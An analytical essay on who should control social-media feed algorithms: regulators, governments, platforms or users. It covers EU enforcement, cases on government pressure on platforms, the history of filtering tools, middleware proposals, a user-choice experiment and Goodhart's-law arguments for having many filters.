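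This flexibility makes the rules vague. There is no agreed measure of harm to "civic discourse", and the company writes the first assessment of its own product. Reducing one risk can also increase another, since demoting more political posts might reduce hostility but restrict expression. A company could remove lawful material because it fears a fine. The Commission, which judges the largest platforms, is a political body with its own views about elections and disinformation.

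Enforcement has been slow, but it now extends to the design of feeds. In December 2024, after Romania annulled the first round of its presidential election, the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok's handling of election risks, including manipulation of its recommender system. In February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission had opened a case against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, but the fine was for misleading verification badges and a lack of transparency about advertising and data, not for how X ranks posts.

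Europe's approach avoids the worst features of China's, because it lets companies choose their filters' objectives and challenge official decisions in court. It also gives outsiders some evidence about how feeds work. It is much harder to tell whether the approach has made any feed better, since a company can produce a careful assessment and change very little.

### Asking without a law

Officials can influence a filter without any of these procedures. During the COVID-19 pandemic, White House staff and federal health officials pressed platforms to act against posts the officials considered misinformation. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued, arguing that the government had used the companies to censor them.

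In June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Murthy v. Missouri* that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake to seek the order they wanted. Justice Barrett wrote that platforms had begun restricting the kinds of posts at issue before much of their contact with officials and had their own reasons to continue. The plaintiffs could not adequately link particular restrictions to particular officials or show that they were likely to suffer the same harm again. The Court therefore did not decide whether the officials had broken the law.

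In May 2024, the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* that officials may criticise speech and try to persuade companies, but may not coerce a private company into punishing or suppressing speech on their behalf. Such coercion is hard to prove, especially when it affects ranking. Someone whose posts lose half their audience would need the platform's records to show that it had demoted the posts, and the government's messages to show why.

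Officials of both parties have applied such pressure. President Trump signed an order against federal censorship on his first day back in office in January 2025. That October, his attorney general, Pam Bondi, said the Justice Department had demanded that Apple remove ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, and Apple removed it. The app's developer sued two months later.

Informal pressure is the least defensible form of state control. Citizens can read a statute and companies can challenge it, but an official's phone call to a platform may leave no public record. A simple improvement would be to require officials to publish their requests to platforms, with exceptions for matters such as criminal investigations. Pressure also works better when few companies control the filters, because an official who wants a story demoted across most of social media then has to call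 only those few.

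## Should users choose, and can they choose well?

The remaining candidate for control is the user. Some arguments for letting users choose their own filters hold even if they choose badly, while others depend on them choosing fairly well.

### The case for user control

The simplest argument for letting users choose is autonomy. A filter affects how somebody spends their time and attention, and adults are normally free to spend those on things other people consider a waste. Someone who wants a feed of nothing but chess doesn't have to show that chess is good for them. This argument doesn't require users to choose better than a company would. It is weaker for children, and it doesn't settle what to do when one person's choice harms somebody else.

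Another argument for letting users choose is that they disagree about values. A reader who follows local politics may want the council report first, while one who enjoys a fight may want the insult. Companies and regulators have no expertise that could settle which reader is right, so they have no good claim to decide for both. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, quoted in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), said that big companies have "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to decide which information to amplify. The argument works well for tastes and values but poorly for facts, since whether a link leads to a scam doesn't depend on who is reading.

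User choice could also create competition. Reisman complained that people cannot leave Facebook's ranking without leaving their friends. If they could change the filter and keep the network, a bad filter would lose users to a better one. But this argument depends on users choosing well more than any other argument for user control does, because competition improves whatever users respond to. If people pick filters as impulsively as they tap on posts, rival providers will compete to make the filter that is hardest to stop using.

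The last argument is that having many filters limits the power of whoever controls one. An owner or official who can alter the only filter can alter what everybody sees. If there were twenty filters of similar size, someone who controlled one could alter what about a twentieth of the audience sees. That would be true even if all twenty were mediocre, but not if nearly everyone ended up using the same one.

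### Filtering as an alternative to censorship

These arguments are older than social media. In 1996 the United States passed the Communications Decency Act, which made it a crime to expose minors to "indecent" material online. Civil liberties groups, librarians and companies such as Microsoft and America Online argued that parents could filter at home instead. Section 230 of the same Act made it national policy to encourage technologies that "maximize user control" over the information people receive, and gave providers of filtering tools some protection from lawsuits. The Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules in 1997. Weitzner explains in *Yelling "Filter" on the Crowded Net* that the decision was based partly on the finding that parents had such tools, so the government did not need to step in.

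The most ambitious of these tools was the Platform for Internet Content Selection (PICS), a labelling standard from the World Wide Web Consortium. Resnick and Miller (1996), in *PICS*, proposed controlling what people receive instead of what publishers distribute, because any single rule about distribution would be too strict for some people and too lax for others. A label might give a page 3 for language, 2 for sex and 0 for violence. Software on a family's computer would block the page if its ratings exceeded limits the parents had set.

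Under PICS, anyone could label a page, including its publisher. The Simon Wiesenthal Center, which campaigns against antisemitism, could label neo-Nazi sites without their cooperation. Resnick (1999), in *PICS, Censorship, & Intellectual Freedom FAQ*, divides the work into six jobs: defining the labels, assigning them, distributing them, writing the filtering software, setting the rules for what to block, and running the filter. One company usually did most of these jobs before PICS, but the standard let a different organisation do each one.

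Weitzner thought the labels should come from many independent groups, rather than from every publisher rating its own pages on one universal scale. After two years, publishers had rated only about 43,000 sites under the leading self-rating scheme, or 2–4% of the web. The scheme could also give a news report of earthquake deaths the same violence rating as a fan site for an action star. But independent labelling was slow to develop too. Weitzner counted more than fifteen filtering products on the market but only two independent rating services that used PICS.

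### Can governments use the same tools?

Lessig (1997), a law professor, called PICS "the devil" in *Tyranny in the Infrastructure*. He pointed out that a filter can run on a reader's own computer, but also on an employer's network, at an internet provider or at a country's border. PICS labels made for parents would work just as well at any of these points, and the reader might have no say. The American Prospect (2001) described such "upstream" filters as widespread in workplaces.

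Resnick replied that a government with a list of banned sites can block them without PICS. Weitzner added that China and Singapore had begun censoring the internet before such labels existed. Both points are right about determined censors, but they are less reassuring about a school board or an employer that would never compile its own list but might use somebody else's. Resnick conceded that PICS made it easier for governments to require blocking based on labels from private groups. He also expected cheaper controls to lead to more control overall. Boston, for example, already required filters on all internet-connected computers in its public schools and on those for children in its libraries.

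Lessig and Resnick later wrote together about how to compare such designs, and one drawback they considered was that a design might enable regulation beyond its original purpose. The same risk applies to feeds. If an independent group labels posts "political" so that readers can hide them, a government can order platforms to hide everything with that label. Filtering software therefore gives users control only if they set the rules and can turn the filter off.

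### The Stanford proposal

In the 1990s the main worry was what children might see, but by 2020 it was the power of the platforms. The Stanford Program on Democracy and the Internet's *Report of the Working Group on Platform Scale*, from a group led by Fukuyama, proposed giving some of that power to middleware that users choose.

The group worried less about how platforms were using their power than about the fact that they had it. It compared that power to a loaded weapon on a table. Fukuyama gave an interview to ProMarket (2020) less than two years before Elon Musk bought Twitter. In it, he warned people who liked Twitter's decision to flag Donald Trump's posts that a conservative owner might buy the company and flag the other side's posts.

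Fukuyama, Richman and Goel (2021), in *How to save democracy from technology*, explain why they preferred middleware to the more familiar remedies:

- Breaking up the companies could take decades in court, and network effects might let one piece of Facebook grow until it dominated again.
- Letting people move their data to a rival works for names and addresses, but records of likes, clicks and searches are hard to transfer because each platform's are different.
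- Stricter privacy law could protect the giants, which already hold huge amounts of data that newcomers would no longer be able to collect.
- Content rules would be unworkable in a country as divided as the United States. Republicans had attacked even the old requirement that broadcasters cover political issues in a balanced way, and regulators dropped it in 1987.

Under Fukuyama and colleagues' plan, a journalism school might offer a filter that favours well-sourced reporting, and a county school board might offer one that favours local issues. Middleware could just add labels such as "unverified" to the platform's own feed, or it could do all the ranking and leave the platform only to supply posts. They wanted something in between, because labels alone would leave the platform in charge, while taking over the whole feed would destroy the platform's business and make it resist.

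One objection is that conspiracy theorists would choose conspiracy filters. Fukuyama answered that they probably would, but that the aim was to stop a dominant platform from spreading such material to tens of millions of people who had not asked for it.

The plan depends heavily on government. Fukuyama told ProMarket that the law would have to make platforms open their systems to middleware providers and probably share advertising revenue with them, since users would not pay enough. A new agency would oversee both. He also said the group would have abandoned the idea if Trump had won the 2020 election, because the agency might have done whatever the White House wanted. Trump returned to office in January 2025, so by Fukuyama's test this version of the plan is no longer safe in the United States. Any version that relies on a powerful regulator carries the same risk, though a law that gave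 the agency less discretion would reduce it.

It was also unclear how many people wanted middleware. In 2021 Fukuyama could point to only one company that rated the accuracy of content in this way, NewsGuard, whose browser add-on scored more than 6,000 news and information sources. One of Fukuyama's Stanford colleagues responded sympathetically in *The Future of Platform Power*, but asked how outsiders would process so much data, who would pay them, who would bear the cost of curation, and what would happen to the private posts of a user's friends.

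### Do people choose what they want?

All these plans assume that users can recognise a filter that is good for them, but their behaviour on platforms gives some reason to doubt this. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. When a guest empties the bowl, the host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills it, though the guest may have been hoping that the host would take it away.

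Kleinberg and colleagues use a mathematical model in which each user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the current post, and if the post appeals to it, the user automatically goes on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, taking into account how long the impulsive self is likely to keep scrolling. The model treats the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants.

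The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of a post to a user who still wants to read.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in that time.
- q is the chance, after each post, that the reflective self wants another.
- p is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive self.

On average, the reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) posts, and each gives a net benefit of v − W. Impulse then keeps the user scrolling for another p/(1 − p) posts, which bring no benefit and cost W each. For a user who opens the app:

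posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 2 and W is 1. The table compares four feeds.

| Feed | q | p | Posts wanted | Posts viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| More compulsive | 0.80 | 0.80 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| As compulsive as the user will accept | 0.80 | 0.83 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

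The second and third feeds both keep the user for nine posts, but one is worth nine times as much to them. A platform that records only the length of visits cannot tell the two apart. If it keeps making the feed more compulsive, visits get longer until the net benefit to the user reaches zero. Beyond that point the reflective self stops opening the app, so the user quits just after their longest visits.

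Engagement can differ from benefit for reasons other than impulse. Someone may spend an hour on a series of instructional videos because they take that long to explain what a good video could explain in two minutes. But Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement gives users nearly the best result available when posts are about equally valuable and few are compulsive.

The model assumes that the platform is trying to help its users, so its failure comes from misreading their behaviour. This is also a problem for middleware, because a browser add-on that re-ranks posts using only a person's activity would make the same mistake, as Kleinberg and colleagues note. An independent provider needs other evidence, such as surveys or a test of whether people leave when the feed suggests a break. People who leave at the first reminder were probably staying on impulse.

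But choosing a filter is different from choosing the next post. Someone who picks a calmer feed on Sunday evening is deciding for the week, with no particular post tempting them. In the model's terms, the reflective self now chooses the filter as well as whether to open the app. The advantage shrinks if the old feed is one tap away, because the impulsive self can then switch back. This extends the argument of Kleinberg and colleagues, who did not model a choice between filters or test their theoretical model on users.

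### What happened when people could switch?

Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues, in *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms*, report a direct test of whether people use such a choice. It took place on MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommendation site, between November 2014 and March 2015. When existing users signed in to a new version of the site, it randomly gave them one of three algorithms:

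- A baseline that relied mainly on films' average ratings and was not tailored to the user's tastes.
- A method that recommended films with rating patterns similar to those of films the user had liked.
- Matrix factorisation, which uses everyone's ratings to infer hidden dimensions of taste.

A notice told users that they could change algorithms with a control at the top of the page. The control gave the algorithms names such as Peasant and Wizard, with only a few words of description. A fourth option, based on groups of films that users picked, was available only to those who switched. The choice mattered because, for an average user, the three starting algorithms filled 72 places with about 54 different films.

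Of 3,005 users, 748 (24.9%) switched at least once. Most of those who switched experimented briefly and then stopped. The median switcher made three changes, the first within ten minutes and the last within 18 hours. Matrix factorisation was the most popular final choice, followed by the similar-films method, with the other two well behind.

This is an encouraging sign that people can choose well. Switchers favoured matrix factorisation without knowing how it worked, and it was also the most accurate of the three starting algorithms at predicting users' ratings. They may partly have liked the idea of personalisation, because the control described the baseline as "non-personalized". But it described both leading methods as "based on ratings", so people had to try them to compare them.

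Ekstrand and colleagues also tried to predict which algorithm each person would choose, but account age, the number of ratings and the variety of films rated did not help. A large platform has more data and might do better, but in this study the only way to find out which algorithm suited someone was to let them try several. That supports giving users the choice even if the company means well.

Films are an easy case, though, because people soon know whether they enjoyed one and the algorithms learned from ratings that users gave deliberately. A person choosing a news filter may never learn what it left out. MovieLens users were also unusually committed, with a median account age of four and a half years and a median of 354 ratings. Most people probably care less about how their feed works.

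### How strong is the default?

The same study shows that defaults strongly influence which algorithm people use. The site assigned each user a starting algorithm at random, and only 539 people, or 18% of all users, ended up with a different one. The rest stayed with their original algorithm or returned to it.

Some of those people may have been satisfied, and others barely came back. Among users the researchers could follow for at least a month, 54.5% of those who never switched signed in again a week or more later, compared with 83.4% of those who switched. The difference probably reflects how keen users already were, and Ekstrand and colleagues could not show that switching caused it.

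Among people who switched, the algorithm they started with had no measurable effect on which one they finally chose. The default apparently kept people from looking at the alternatives but didn't change what they liked once they looked.

A poor default did prompt more people to try another algorithm. The published figures imply that about 300 of the switchers started on the baseline, the weakest algorithm, and about 200 on matrix factorisation. If the site divided users evenly, about 30% of those who started on the baseline switched, compared with about 20% of those who started on matrix factorisation. The option to switch therefore puts some pressure on whoever sets the default, but most people who started with the weakest algorithm never tried another.

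In the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, about a quarter of participants already used the chronological feed. The share among all users could be quite different, and we can't tell from this figure how many of the rest knew about the setting and preferred the ranked feed. Still, a substantial minority uses a simple switch on a large platform.

### Is it enough to choose someone you trust?

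Supporters of user choice have long argued that people don't need to understand weights or probabilities to choose well. In 1996 Resnick and Miller suspected that setting the rules would be too complicated for many parents, and suggested that UNICEF could supply ready-made ones. Resnick later imagined a parent installing a church group's rules with one click. People choose newspapers and doctors in much the same way, by reputation.

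This makes the task much easier, and users can leave some of the checking to others. Weitzner noted that computer and consumer magazines had begun to test filtering products against each other, which pushed the makers to improve. A few demanding users and reviewers can raise quality for everyone if they can see what a filter does.

In the 1990s users often could not choose well, because most makers of filtering software published their general criteria but kept the lists of blocked sites secret. Weitzner reports that some products blocked sites about homosexuality, feminism or safe sex, and that one blocked his own organisation, the Center for Democracy and Technology, for discussing policy on bomb-making information. A parent who trusted the maker would have had little chance of noticing these blocks.

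Even if users trust an organisation's values, it may also be unable to measure what it values. UNICEF, for example, might want children to see worthwhile videos but still promote compulsive ones if it ranked videos by viewing time. Users would have to trust both its intentions and its methods, and the intentions are much easier for them to judge.

A provider that many people trust also becomes powerful. Resnick warned that a popular labelling service could mark down its commercial or political rivals, and he proposed watching such services closely and keeping enough of them in business that users could leave. Such providers raise some of the same concerns as platforms, on a smaller scale, but they are still an improvement if users can drop them without losing touch with their friends.

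Choosing a provider is easier than choosing an algorithm, but people still have to make the choice, and three quarters of MovieLens users did not change a setting that took a couple of clicks. Even if users had good providers to choose from, whoever sets the default would probably decide what most people see. If the platform sets it, the platform could satisfy a law on user choice by offering a hundred alternatives and still keep most of its influence.

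One response is to make people choose a filter when they join, with none preselected. They would then not end up with the platform's filter just because they never changed it, although many might pick the first or most familiar name. Another is to regulate only the default. California, for example, sets a default time limit on minors' personalised feeds and lets parents change the limit. This approach gives the state some of the power that user choice was meant to keep from it, but less than if it dictated everyone's filter.

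Defaults can also differ between users. MovieLens started different people on different algorithms and let them switch, so even those who never switched did not all depend on the same one.

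## Why might many filters protect against a wrong objective?

Giving people different defaults, as MovieLens did, could be useful even if nobody ever switched. If one of the algorithms turned out to be bad, only some of the users would have it. The portfolio argument extends this idea to information filters in general. Nobody seems to have published the argument in quite this form, so the version below is a reconstruction:

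1. Nobody knows the right objective for an information filter.
2. A filter that optimises a flawed proxy hard enough can make things worse by the standard the proxy was meant to measure.
3. Filters with different objectives make partly different mistakes.
4. So if people use several such filters, each mistake reaches fewer of them and society loses less.

Wolfram (2019), in *Testifying at the Senate about A.I.-Selected Content on the Internet*, makes a similar argument, but about manipulation rather than a mistaken objective. He told a US Senate subcommittee that platforms should let outside "final ranking providers" order the posts, and called a platform's single AI a "single point of failure". If someone works out how to get bad content through that one AI, the content spreads everywhere, but with many providers it will probably get through only some of them. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues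 (2023), in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, make a related point about jobs and education, that a flaw in a test of ability matters far more when it is the only test a society has.

A familiar analogy is farming, where one disease can destroy the whole harvest if everyone plants the same crop. But Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against drawing a conclusion about algorithms from a quick comparison with crops. Each premise needs its own support, and the conclusion needs an extra assumption.

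### Does anyone know the right objective?

Stray and colleagues wrote in 2021 that there is no single definition of value for a recommender to follow. This is partly a philosophical problem and partly a result of political disagreement, and the right answer also varies with context. The 2022 survey by Stray and colleagues gives examples of conflicting values. Letting people say anything can make others feel threatened. A platform that infers a user's illness from their behaviour might get them help early but would reduce their privacy.

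Wolfram argues that no finite list of principles could define a workable system of ethics, because new cases will always require new rules. The portfolio argument depends only on the weaker claim that well-informed people have a real chance of being wrong about the objective.

Diversity among filters is useful even when we partly know the right objective. Nearly everyone agrees that a filter should drop links that steal passwords, and every filter in a portfolio can do so. Diversity helps with the choices on which people disagree or lack evidence.

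### How a good proxy goes bad

The claim that optimising a proxy can backfire is a version of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. He observed in 1975 that a pattern in the data tends to break down once people start using it to control something. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways this can happen, which might look like this in a feed:

- Regressional: predicted clicks only partly reflect a post's value, so the top post is usually less valuable than its score suggests.
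- Extremal: longer viewing usually means more interest, but the very longest viewing times may come from compulsive scrolling.
- Causal: good discussions attract replies, but provoking replies does not create a good discussion.
- Adversarial: publishers learn that replies count and write posts to fish for them.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out when optimising a proxy becomes useless and when it becomes harmful. The paper treats an item's score as its true value plus an error, and supposes that someone keeps only the highest-scoring items. An item can score very highly because it is valuable or because its error is large, so the result depends on how common extreme errors are.

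If errors follow a bell curve, extreme ones are so rare that high scores remain informative even when selection is fairly strict. Under a power law, extreme errors are much more common. If true value also has an upper limit, the highest scores are mostly due to error. In that case, as selection gets stricter, the average value of the chosen items first rises and then falls back to what random selection would give.

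This can happen even when a proxy correlates closely with true value. For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rule of thumb that selecting a smaller share of items than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between score and true value. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about 14%. X's 2025 code kept 50 of about 1,700 candidates, or 3%, and staying within the limit at that share would require a correlation of about 0.9996. We don't know whether X's errors follow a power law, so we can't conclude that its feed is past the limit. But the rule shows that a high correlation in ordinary data is not enough to make strong optimisation safe.

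El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender whose user gradually comes to want more of whatever it shows. The proxy measured the user's satisfaction correctly except that it underestimated this habit. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the proxy and true satisfaction correlated at 0.8. The best algorithm scored 56,539 on true satisfaction, but the one that did best on the proxy scored only 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the example suggestive rather than compelling. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern in a wide range of simulated tasks, where training harder on a proxy often lowered performance on the true goal after a certain point.

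Real feeds have not clearly reached that point. In the 2023 Twitter experiment, participants slightly preferred the engagement-ranked tweets overall, though not the political ones. But the study did not measure effects on society, where the proxy may be weakest.

### Do different filters make different mistakes?

Two filters can be equally good on average and still treat individual items differently. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier research on this "Rashomon effect", in which many equally accurate models make conflicting predictions about the same person. Filters with different objectives should differ even more. Clickbait, for example, is more likely to get past a filter that counts clicks than one that counts viewing time.

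But filters also share some mistakes. Providers may receive the same candidate posts from a platform, learn from the same records of behaviour or build on the same AI model. They may also all ignore something that nobody knows how to measure. A portfolio gives less protection when its filters make similar mistakes.

### What does spreading people out do to the risk?

Suppose we could score how well a filter serves its users. Before anyone has tried the filters, they all have the same expected score, with a standard deviation of s. The correlation between any two filters' scores is r, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always succeed or fail together.

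If n filters each serve an equal share of the population, the average score has this variance:

variance = (1/n²) × [n × s² + n(n − 1) × r × s²] = s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

The first term in the square brackets adds up each filter's own variance, and the second adds up the covariance between each pair of filters. The table shows the standard deviation of the average, which is the square root of its variance, when s is 10.

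| Number of filters | r = 0.2 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 7.7 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 9.2 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 9.0 |
| Unlimited | 4.5 | 8.9 |

Five filters with mostly separate errors remove 40% of the spread, while five with mostly shared errors remove only 8%. Going from five filters to twenty adds little in either case. A portfolio therefore benefits more from filters that differ than from many similar ones.

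Users also have to be spread fairly evenly across the filters. If 80% of people stay on the default and four other filters have 5% each, the standard deviation at r = 0.2 is about 8.5, because the 1/n in the formula becomes the sum of the squared shares, here 0.65. Those five filters protect society less than two filters of equal size would.

None of this changes the expected score. If every filter has an expected score of 50, so does any combination of them. The conclusion of the portfolio argument therefore needs an extra assumption: that one large loss is worse than several small losses that add up to the same amount. A common way to express this is to subtract a penalty from the mean:

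value = mean − ½ × k × variance

The number k measures how much someone dislikes risk. With k = 0.05, the penalty is 2.5 points for a single filter (½ × 0.05 × 100) and 0.9 points for five filters at r = 0.2 (½ × 0.05 × 36). Someone with this k would therefore accept a mean up to 1.6 points lower in order to have five filters. The mean might be lower, for instance, because dividing users and engineers among five filters made each one slightly worse. At r = 0.8, the largest acceptable drop in the mean is only 0.4 points.

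Individual users get no such protection. Each still relies on one filter with a standard deviation of 10, and spreading people across several filters only makes it less likely that everyone has a bad one at the same time. That helps with outcomes that depend on the whole population, such as an election or the response to an epidemic. If the harm is just the total number of evenings people waste, five filters don't help, because the expected total is the same.

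The mean can rise if people have different needs and choose filters that suit them. *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026) describes earlier studies in which choosing an algorithm benefited both users and the makers of niche content. Matching filters to needs is a separate argument for choice, and it would hold even if everyone knew exactly how good each filter was.

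### How much could society gain by learning?

So far, nobody in the example has learned anything. If people can observe how well the filters work and move to the best one, the mean rises too. When scores follow a bell curve, the best of five independent filters is on average 1.16 standard deviations better than a typical one. Errors that all the filters share don't help anyone choose between them, so only the remaining differences count:

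expected gain = 1.16 × s × √(1 − r)

With s = 10 and r = 0.2, this gain is 10.4 points, more than six times the 1.6 points from reducing risk. At r = 0.8 it is still 5.2 points. The gain also keeps growing with more filters, reaching about 16.7 points with twenty filters at r = 0.2. If these assumptions are roughly right, the best reason to have many filters is that society can find out which ones work.

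Ten points is a best case, though, because measurements of a filter's score always contain some error. If each measurement has its own random error with a standard deviation of 20, the filter that looks best is often not the best, and the expected gain at r = 0.2 falls from 10.4 points to 4.2. An unlucky early result can also drive people away from a good filter before anyone finds out how good it is, as Hedden and Raghavan discuss.

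Lock-in reduces the gain further. On MovieLens, only about a quarter of users ever tried another algorithm. If a quarter of people move to the filter that looks best and the rest don't, the average gain falls from 4.2 points to about 1.1. Someone who sets defaults could recover much of the lost gain by switching the others, but society would then depend on that person's judgment.

Deciding what counts as the best result is harder. Users can tell whether they enjoy a feed, but not whether it has made their country's politics worse. If they all move to the most enjoyable filter, enjoyment becomes the proxy for a good result, and competition between filters optimises it strongly. Goodhart's law then applies to the market as well as to each filter. Comparing filters is also difficult because people choose their own. People who choose a calm feed may already have been calmer than others before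 they used it.

A single company can also learn by testing several versions of its filter on random groups of users. This gives cleaner comparisons than independent filters do. But the company will usually judge the results by its own objective, so the tests may help it pursue the wrong objective more efficiently. Independent filters are more useful when people disagree about what to measure.

As people learn which filter seems to work best and switch to it, they also lose the protection that diversity provides. Once everyone has switched, society is back to one filter, which may later fail. To keep the protection, some people would have to stay with filters that look slightly worse and accept some disadvantage to themselves.

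### When do many filters make things worse?

More filters also mean more chances for one to go badly wrong. Suppose each of five filters has an independent 5% chance of being disastrous. The chance that at least one is disastrous is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, but the chance of at least three disastrous filters is only about 0.12%. If everyone used one such filter, the chance of a disaster would be 5%.

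Whether five filters are safer than one therefore depends on how many people must be affected before serious harm follows. Five filters are about forty times safer if a false story has to reach most voters to change a national election, but more than four times as dangerous if one badly misinformed community is enough to start a measles outbreak.

Many harms lie between these extremes. The next table gives the expected harm under three assumptions, with harm set to 1 when one fifth of the population has a disastrous filter.

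| How total harm grows | One filter for everyone | Five independent filters |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all after the first fifth | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| In proportion to the people affected | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| With the square of the people affected | 1.25 | 0.30 |

Spreading people across many filters reduces expected harm only when harm grows faster than the number of people affected. This is the same assumption about large losses, applied to disasters.

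These figures also assume that the filters fail independently. Suppose a shared fault has a 1% chance of making all five disastrous, while each filter's total risk is still 5%. The chance that a majority fail then rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%, so a rare shared fault can contribute more to the risk than all the separate faults combined.

Research on banks shows another way diversity can backfire. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, a 2011 paper by Nicholas Beale and colleagues, suggested that banks should hold different investments so that fewer of them fail at once. Kobayashi (2012), in *Diversity among banks may increase systemic risk*, tested this with five simulated banks that also lent to each other. Because one bank's failure could bring down its lenders, the advantage of diversity disappeared, and in this model it was better to make each bank as safe as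 possible.

Similarly, if users of a careless filter repost its rumours to friends who use other filters, one failure could reach everyone. We would need evidence, rather than these formulas, to know how often this happens. Kobayashi also found that the largest banks were the most dangerous spreaders of failure, and recommended protecting them first. The closest equivalent in a system of filters would be to hold the default filter to the strictest standard.

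### Why not mix the objectives in one filter?

A simpler way to hedge is to give everyone one filter that combines several objectives. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives an example that shows both the appeal and the main weakness of this approach.

They imagine a platform with four goals: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four amounts. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100. The best possible feed has 5 of each, for a total of 20.

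A filter that counts only two of the four goals, such as revenue and engagement quality, pushes those two up to about 7.1 each and lets diversity and well-being fall as far as they can. If they can fall to zero, the total is 14.1. If half the population uses this filter and the other half uses one that counts only diversity and well-being, each person still gets 14.1. A single filter that counts all four gives everybody 20. When designers can measure everything that matters, combining the goals in one filter is much better than dividing people among filters with different goals.

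But community well-being is extremely hard to measure. A mixed filter that leaves it out reaches 17.3 on the other three, with no well-being. If well-being can fall far below zero, the total can be much worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under fairly general conditions, fully optimising any incomplete objective can do unlimited damage if something it omits can get bad enough. Separate filters protect against this only if at least one provider counts what the others omit.

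There is similar evidence from AI language models, which developers often train with a reward model, a program that scores answers as a proxy for human judgment. Combining several reward models reduces the risk that the language model learns to exploit the errors of any one of them. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that if the errors are unbiased, adding more reward models brings the result closer to what a perfect reward model would give. But combining reward models does not stop the language model from exploiting errors they share, and *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found real examples of this.

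Mixing also requires someone to set the weights without knowing the right objective. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) analyses how a recommender should weight behaviours such as clicks, likes and shares, based on how well each indicates value, how easily publishers can manipulate it and how accurately the system can predict it. But the method requires some prior idea of what is valuable, and people disagree about that. Even with carefully chosen weights, a single formula also gives manipulators one target.

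Another option is to prepare for the worst case. Karwowski and colleagues developed a training method for when the true goal is uncertain, which chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable of the possible goals. A feed built this way might never be terrible by any standard its designers considered, but it could be dull by all of them. It could also still be terrible by a standard they did not consider.

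Users could instead mix whole filters. Wolfram suggested that someone might get 80% of their posts from their usual provider and 20% from providers with very different views. Mixing protects each individual, which spreading people across different filters does not. If the effects simply add up, the combined effect on a person who takes a fifth of their posts from each of five filters has a standard deviation of 6.0 instead of 10.

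If everybody did this, however, everybody would be exposed to the same failures. In the example with a 5% risk per filter, there would be a 23% chance that the whole population received some posts from a disastrous filter. That might be harmless if a few bad posts have little effect, but not if one convincing rumour can do serious harm. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* describes the same tension in finance, where a bank makes itself safer by diversifying, but many banks may diversify in the same way.

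Providers may also become too similar without anyone planning it. VoxEU's *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* argues that a bank has no reason to consider the risk it creates for others by resembling them. Similarly, a filter provider that copies a successful rival gains users and has no reason to consider that this leaves society less protected against a wrong objective.

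### What if the uncertainty is about values?

Philosophers study a similar choice in their work on moral uncertainty, which means not knowing which moral view is correct. Suppose an official is 60% confident that filters should mainly help people become well informed and 40% confident that they should mainly help people get along. A filter is worth 10 points per person if it has the right aim and nothing if it doesn't.

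If the official gives everyone the first filter, the expected value is 6 points. Dividing people 60/40 yields 6 points if the first aim is right and 4 if the second is, for an expected value of 5.2. Someone who only wants the highest expected value should therefore choose one filter, even while quite unsure about it. Dividing people makes sense for someone willing to give up 0.8 points to avoid a 40% chance of getting nothing. Under the earlier risk penalty, with k = 0.05, the single filter still scores higher, 5.4 to 5.2, but dividing people scores higher when k is above about 0.07.

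Some philosophers would instead give each moral view influence in proportion to how likely it is to be true, like parties in a parliament. This might produce a compromise. A filter that informed people civilly and was worth 7 points under either aim would beat both the single filter and the 60/40 division. Such a compromise works well when the aims are compatible, but separate filters are more useful when it would satisfy nobody.

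Uncertainty is also different from disagreement. Two citizens may each be completely sure what filters are for and want opposite things. Letting them choose their own filters respects both, but it protects society from error only if the filters they choose happen to have different faults.

Many filters could protect against a wrong objective even if users didn't choose among them. A company could build five filters and assign people to them at random, which would spread users more evenly than a free choice that leaves most on the default. But the same staff would probably overlook the same things in all five, and a single owner could change them all at once.

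## What do models comparing one algorithm with many show?

In the portfolio calculation, every filter was equally good on average, so spreading people across several reduced the risk without changing the expected result. Other researchers have asked whether using many algorithms can also improve the average. They call everyone relying on one algorithm a monoculture, and different people relying on different ones a polyculture. Most of their models are about hiring, where it is fairly clear what a good decision is.

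### How a better algorithm can leave everyone worse off

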